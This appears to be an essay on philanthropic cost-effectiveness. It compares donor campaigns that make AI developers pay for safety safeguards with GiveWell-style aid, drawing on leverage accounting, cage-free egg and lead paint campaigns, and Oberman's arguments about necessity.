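| Chance of success | Lives saved on success | Only the donor's money | Plus half the developer's cost | Everyone's money |
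|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 percent | 10,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 | $42,000 |
| 20 percent | 10,000 | $500 | $20,500 | $40,500 |
| 5 percent | 1,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $420,000 |
| 5 percent | 100,000 | $200 | $2,200 | $4,200 |

If the safeguards would save 100,000 lives, the campaign beats aid whichever costs she counts. If they would save 1,000, or if the chance of success is 1 percent, the campaign loses to aid either way. At a 5 percent chance of success, which costs she counts can change the ranking only if the safeguards would save between 4,000 and 84,000 lives.

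The hypothetical company whose model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people could avert 60 expected deaths by spending $100 million on safeguards. A campaign with a 5 percent chance of securing those safeguards would save three lives on average. To save more lives per dollar than aid, the campaign would have to cost less than $15,000, even if the donor ignored the company's spending.

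To save 10,000 expected lives, the safeguards would have to reduce the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point, or the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 800,000. So a donor who takes extinction seriously can easily conclude that the campaign is worth funding, while someone who expects at most a few thousand deaths will usually prefer the nets.

### What aid costs

The figure of $5,000 is close to the estimates of GiveWell, a research group that looks for the most cost-effective charities. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives these averages for its grants from 2022 to 2024:

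| Program | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

An additional donation may achieve less per dollar than the average donation. GiveWell (2021) gives a hypothetical example in which the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets, spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saving a life costs $5,000. It spends the next $2 million in places with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000.

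GiveWell is also growing quickly. In its *Metrics Report 2025*, it expects its 2025 grants to save about 86,000 lives and its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $427 million.

With more to spend, GiveWell can fund programs that do somewhat less good per dollar. It compares programs with giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. As of May 2026, it funds programs that do at least six times as much good per dollar as this benchmark, down from a usual threshold of ten times in 2024. By the values GiveWell used in 2024, a program whose only benefit was preventing young children's deaths from malaria would reach ten times the benchmark at about $3,400 a life, and six times at about $5,700. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough", but they rest on far better evidence than any estimate of *p* or *L* for an AI campaign.

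### How GiveWell counts other people's money

Aid charities also rely on other people's money, and GiveWell has changed how it counts that money. *Revisiting leverage* (GiveWell, 2018) explains the options with a hypothetical charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

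In 2011, GiveWell counted all the money, which gives a cost of $10 a life. From 2014 to 2016, it discounted the government's money, in this case by half, which gives $7.50. Since 2017, it has counted only the charity's $5,000 but subtracted the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, so the charity saves 750 lives at about $6.67 each.

This last method seems the best for a donor, because it asks what would be different if she gave. Here is what it implies for the AI campaign, when aid costs $5,000 a life:

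| Value of the developer's $400 million in its other use, compared with aid | Lives to subtract on success | Donor's cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $2,000 |
| 1 percent | 800 | $2,170 |
| 7.5 percent | 6,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 percent | 8,000 | $10,000 |

The break-even point is again 7.5 percent, but it now depends on what the money would otherwise achieve rather than on who deserves to lose it. At 12.5 percent, the campaign would do no good.

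Suppose the money would otherwise go to well-off shareholders. GiveWell treats doubling someone's spending as equally valuable no matter how much they already spend. By that measure, an extra dollar does about a hundredth as much good for a shareholder who lives on $215 a day as for someone who lives on $2.15. A dollar of aid at GiveWell's threshold does six times as much good as a dollar given to the poorer person, and so about 600 times as much as a dollar given to the shareholder. Taking $400 million from such shareholders would then be as bad as taking about $670,000 from aid, and the campaign would cost about $2,030 a life.

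The $42,000 figure came from adding up everyone's dollars, which treated a shareholder's dollar as if it would otherwise have bought malaria nets. Correcting this greatly strengthens the case for the campaign, but it does not support the claim that wrongful risks are cheaper to prevent than natural ones. The shareholders' losses count for little because the shareholders are rich, and that would be just as true if the developer were innocent. A campaign that persuaded a government to tax rich people to build a flood embankment would have the same advantage.

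The developer might also have used the $400 million to build something valuable, but even the 500 deaths from the delayed treatment in the earlier example are well below the 6,000 needed to make aid the better choice. If the developer would instead have used the money to train a more dangerous model, diverting it would do extra good. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, a forum post, argues that people who influence other people's giving should pay close attention to how the money would otherwise be used.

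### When several groups claim the same lives

Counting only one's own money is riskier when several groups do it. Suppose the campaign needs $1 million each from a donor, a law firm and a state, and would fail if any one of them withheld it. Each could correctly say that its $1 million saves 500 lives on average, and that spending it on aid would save only 200. But together they spend $3 million to save 500 lives, when the same money spent on aid would have saved 600. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more of other funders' money a donor claims to have drawn in, the more likely it is that another funder has drawn in the donor's.

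A donor should also ask whether others would have paid without her. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates the chance that one of two large international funders would pay for a preventive malaria medicine program if GiveWell did not. The chance was 20 percent in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. This is one important reason GiveWell rated the program at about 30 times its benchmark in Sokoto and only 11 times in Togo. If California would probably force OpenAI to secure its tests anyway, a donor who funds a similar suit is, like a donor to the Togo program, probably paying for something that would have happened without her.

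### Whether a cost the developer already owed should count

A donor could object that the $400 million was never a cost of her campaign. Suppose an inspector makes a builder add a fire escape that he left out to save money. The fire escape seems to be part of the cost of the building, not of the inspection. Likewise, if it is wrong to build a model without safeguards, the safeguards seem to be part of the cost of the model.

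This is a good account of who should pay, but the cost remains. Engineers who work on safeguards for a year cannot do other work that year, no matter who owed the safeguards. A donor who gave the developer's losses no weight would have no reason to prefer safeguards that cost $40 million to equally good ones that cost $400 million. But necessity requires her to choose the cheaper ones, however culpable the developer is.

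Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, suggests a way to decide which losses count as costs of a war. In one example, a state could recover a worthless strip of land by re-equipping its army, but it then couldn't afford food imports, and a million of its people would starve. In another, a rich state could instead spend its war budget on a new TV for everyone in the world. Oberman counts the famine as a cost of the first war because the state has a duty to prevent it, but he doesn't count the missing TVs as a cost of the second because nobody is entitled to a free TV.

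Profits that a developer could earn only by skipping safeguards would not count under the same test, because its shareholders were never entitled to them. But Oberman's test is for judging whether a war is unjust. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible also cares about benefits that nobody is entitled to, so she still has some reason to count the profits, though perhaps not much.

It also matters whether the developer's money pays for work or is transferred to someone else. If a court fined a developer $400 million and the state used the money to cut other taxes, shareholders would lose about as much as taxpayers gained. A donor should then count only what is lost in the transfer, such as legal fees. But if safeguards keep hundreds of engineers busy, the donor should count the engineers' time, because nobody else can use it.

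### Campaigns that made other people pay

Nobody seems to have measured the cost-effectiveness of making AI developers pay for prevention, but activists have made other industries pay for changes. The largest body of evidence is about campaigns that, since about 2015, have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL’s corporate cage-free campaigns* estimates that each dollar the charity spent on these campaigns from 2015 to 2024 spared about two hens from cages. The charity took the number of hens covered by companies' pledges, subtracted the unfulfilled portion of each pledge and the share of credit due to other groups, and divided the result by its own costs. It has not published the underlying data, because it worries that people would misinterpret them.

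The estimate leaves out what the food companies paid. Open Philanthropy's *Crunch time for cage-free* reports that American producers spend 19 cents more on a dozen cage-free eggs. A hen lays roughly 25 dozen eggs a year, so keeping her out of a cage costs producers about $4.75 a year, compared with about 50 cents for the campaign. Counting the producers' money would make the campaigns look about ten times as expensive.

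Customers may pay more or less than the producers' extra cost. In most American states, supermarkets charged between $1 and $2.50 more for a dozen cage-free eggs than for a dozen caged ones. But in Michigan, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same as its cheapest caged eggs in Chicago. These are only a few prices, but they suggest that stores charge extra for cage-free eggs partly because some customers will pay for them, and that a rule covering every egg can cost customers much less than the price difference where both kinds are sold.

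Estimates of the campaigns' success vary a great deal:

- Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* estimates that the charity's work to hold companies to their cage-free pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar.
- Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* has its range in the title, and cautions that past results may not predict what another dollar would achieve.

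Part of the difference comes from what the researchers think would have happened without the campaigns. The Humane League assumes that hens would almost certainly have stayed in cages, while other evaluators assume that the campaigns only made the change happen sooner.

Companies also break promises. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024. But more than 1,000 pledges came due in 2025, and several large companies missed that deadline, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* describes how Kroger, one of America's largest supermarket chains, failed to keep its pledge. Mukha (2026), in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, reports that most companies that promised cage-free eggs in China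 by 2025 have not delivered. The 92 percent figure also counts a small restaurant chain's pledge the same as Kroger's, so it may overstate the share of hens that benefited.

Even so, Open Philanthropy, which funds work on farm animal welfare, estimates that the campaigns have spared over 300 million hens from cages. It acknowledges that recent progress at companies such as Walmart and Kroger may be due mainly to state laws. For AI, this means *p* should be the chance that a developer actually spends the money, which may be much lower than the chance that it promises to. Risks inside a company's testing environment are also harder to count than hens in cages.

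### Lead paint

Campaigns for rules on lead paint are closer to aid, because they mostly help people in poorer countries. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that helps governments introduce and enforce such rules, estimates that its programs in 13 countries prevent the loss of a year of healthy life, or an equivalent amount of income, for every $4.49 spent. It uses an older GiveWell model to calculate that giving cash to poor people achieves the same for $746.

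LEEP counts about $4 million spent by the charity and governments, but nothing spent by paint makers or their customers. It expects the rules to keep lead paint out of 414 million homes by 2100. If lead-free paint cost $1 more per home, an invented figure, this would add $414 million, and LEEP's cost figure would rise from $4.49 to about $464. GiveWell has since concluded that the cash program used for comparison is three to four times as good as it had thought, which would lower that program's figure from $746 to between about $190 and $250. So if we count everyone's money and assume an extra $1 per home, we could conclude that cash is better than lead paint rules.

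That conclusion is probably wrong. Many families would gladly pay an extra dollar to keep lead away from their own children, and a dollar spent this way does not take a dollar away from aid. But the example shows how much a small cost can matter when spread over millions of people. LEEP's estimate, which has a range of $0.78 to $12.93, is also mostly a projection, because many of the countries had not started enforcing their rules when LEEP made the model.

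The evidence on tobacco is better, because economists can measure how smoking changes when prices rise. The World Health Organization estimates that raising cigarette prices by 10 percent through taxes reduces smoking by about 4 percent in rich countries and 5 percent in poorer ones. Smokers, whom the tax is meant to protect, pay much of it, as they did with the American tobacco settlements.

### Is the contrast with aid real?

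Some donors may feel that a death from a developer's recklessness is worse than a death from malaria, and so more important to prevent. Oberman tests this by asking whether you should save 100 people from arson or 101 from a fire caused by lightning. He thinks you should clearly save the 101. He allows that arson might break a tie, but a tiebreaker would hardly affect a comparison between $2,000 and $5,000. So if wrongful risks deserve priority, it must be because someone else can pay to prevent them.

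A donor who is willing to give away $1 million might have to give it where it will do much more good, even though she could have kept it, unless that would burden her more in some other way. Oberman has an example that supports this. Suppose you are escaping from a burning building and see a baby and a caged parrot. Carrying either would put your life at risk, so you may leave both. But if you decide to take the risk, you have to save the baby.

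Oberman also argues that a war to protect a million foreigners can be unnecessary if the same state could protect as many by reducing poverty. If we apply this argument to campaigns, a charity with no special tie to the people a developer endangers might have to choose aid whenever aid would protect as many. The argument conflicts with the view that necessity compares only different ways of pursuing one aim. Requiring aid in such cases seems too strict for a government, which has a special responsibility to protect its own citizens from a dangerous company. It is more plausible for a charity that says it wants to save lives anywhere.

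Poverty also has human causes, so treating it as a natural disaster is misleading. Oberman points out that economists widely agree that violence, discrimination and bad government play a crucial role in causing it. In *Poverty and Violence*, Pogge (2013) also blames the international rules discussed earlier, though he denies that they would justify a war to redistribute wealth. More specific wrongs also kill poor people, such as when a factory poisons a river or a criminal sells fake malaria drugs. A charity could try to make the wrongdoers pay, just as it could with an AI developer.

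So the donor should compare the AI campaign with the best global health campaigns as well as with malaria nets. Suppose saving a person from an AI disaster adds 40 years of healthy life on average. At $2,000 a life, the AI campaign then costs $50 per year of healthy life, about eleven times LEEP's $4.49. Both figures exclude what the industry pays. LEEP may not be able to use another $1 million equally well, but if it can, a donor who counts only what the charities spend should fund LEEP's campaign against lead paint.

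Donors who fight natural causes of death also commonly share the cost with others. In 2018, GiveWell estimated that governments and drug companies bore about 60 percent of the cost of deworming programs supported by one charity. But the share others pay can be much smaller. In GiveWell's model for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the grant covers about 94 percent of the cost and the government covers the rest, according to the forum discussion *Estimating global health overhead costs*. The AI campaign is unusual because the developer would pay $400 for every dollar the donor spends.

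This support can also disappear. When governments cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs the cuts created. A donor who helped replace the lost aid was taking up the slack for governments.

### Estimates for AI safety

There are few published estimates to compare with GiveWell's. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, an online discussion from September 2025, one participant knew of only one serious attempt, a set of models that the researcher Nuño Sempere made in 2021. The participant said that any such estimate would rely on made-up, highly uncertain numbers, that readers would disagree about them, and that small changes to them could greatly change the result. An estimate can still be useful, because a donor who refuses to write down her guesses still has to act on them.

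*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a forum post from 2026, estimates how much good one additional early-career researcher does. The estimate combines the size of the risk, how much research reduces it, how many people are in danger, and the chance that someone else would have done the same work. Under assumptions that its author considers very conservative, the researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars given to GiveWell's charities. At $5,000 per life saved, $3 million would save 600 people. The author warns that the result is very sensitive to some unknown inputs.

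In an older model, AI safety work costs between $16 and $12,000 for each life saved in the present generation. At $16, it is over 300 times as cost-effective as aid, and at $12,000 it is less than half as cost-effective. Neither estimate is for a lawsuit or a campaign, and a researcher who invents a better safeguard doesn't necessarily make anyone pay for it, so donors can't use these numbers for *p* or *d*.

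Economists have also asked how much a whole society should spend to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. He calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of national output a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. He notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of its output during the coronavirus pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

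A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000) objects that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, which is 2,000 times cheaper. The objection is reasonable if someone can choose between the two uses of the money, but a regulator deciding whether to make a developer spend $400 million usually can't. In the invented case, the prevention costs $42,000 a life even counting everyone's money, so it is an excellent use of the developer's money by American standards.

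If the $400 million were spent on aid, it would save 80,000 people instead of 10,000. But a court is unlikely to order an AI developer to buy malaria nets, and the donor controls only her own $1 million. She can use it to save about 200 people through aid, or to take a 5 percent chance of saving 10,000.
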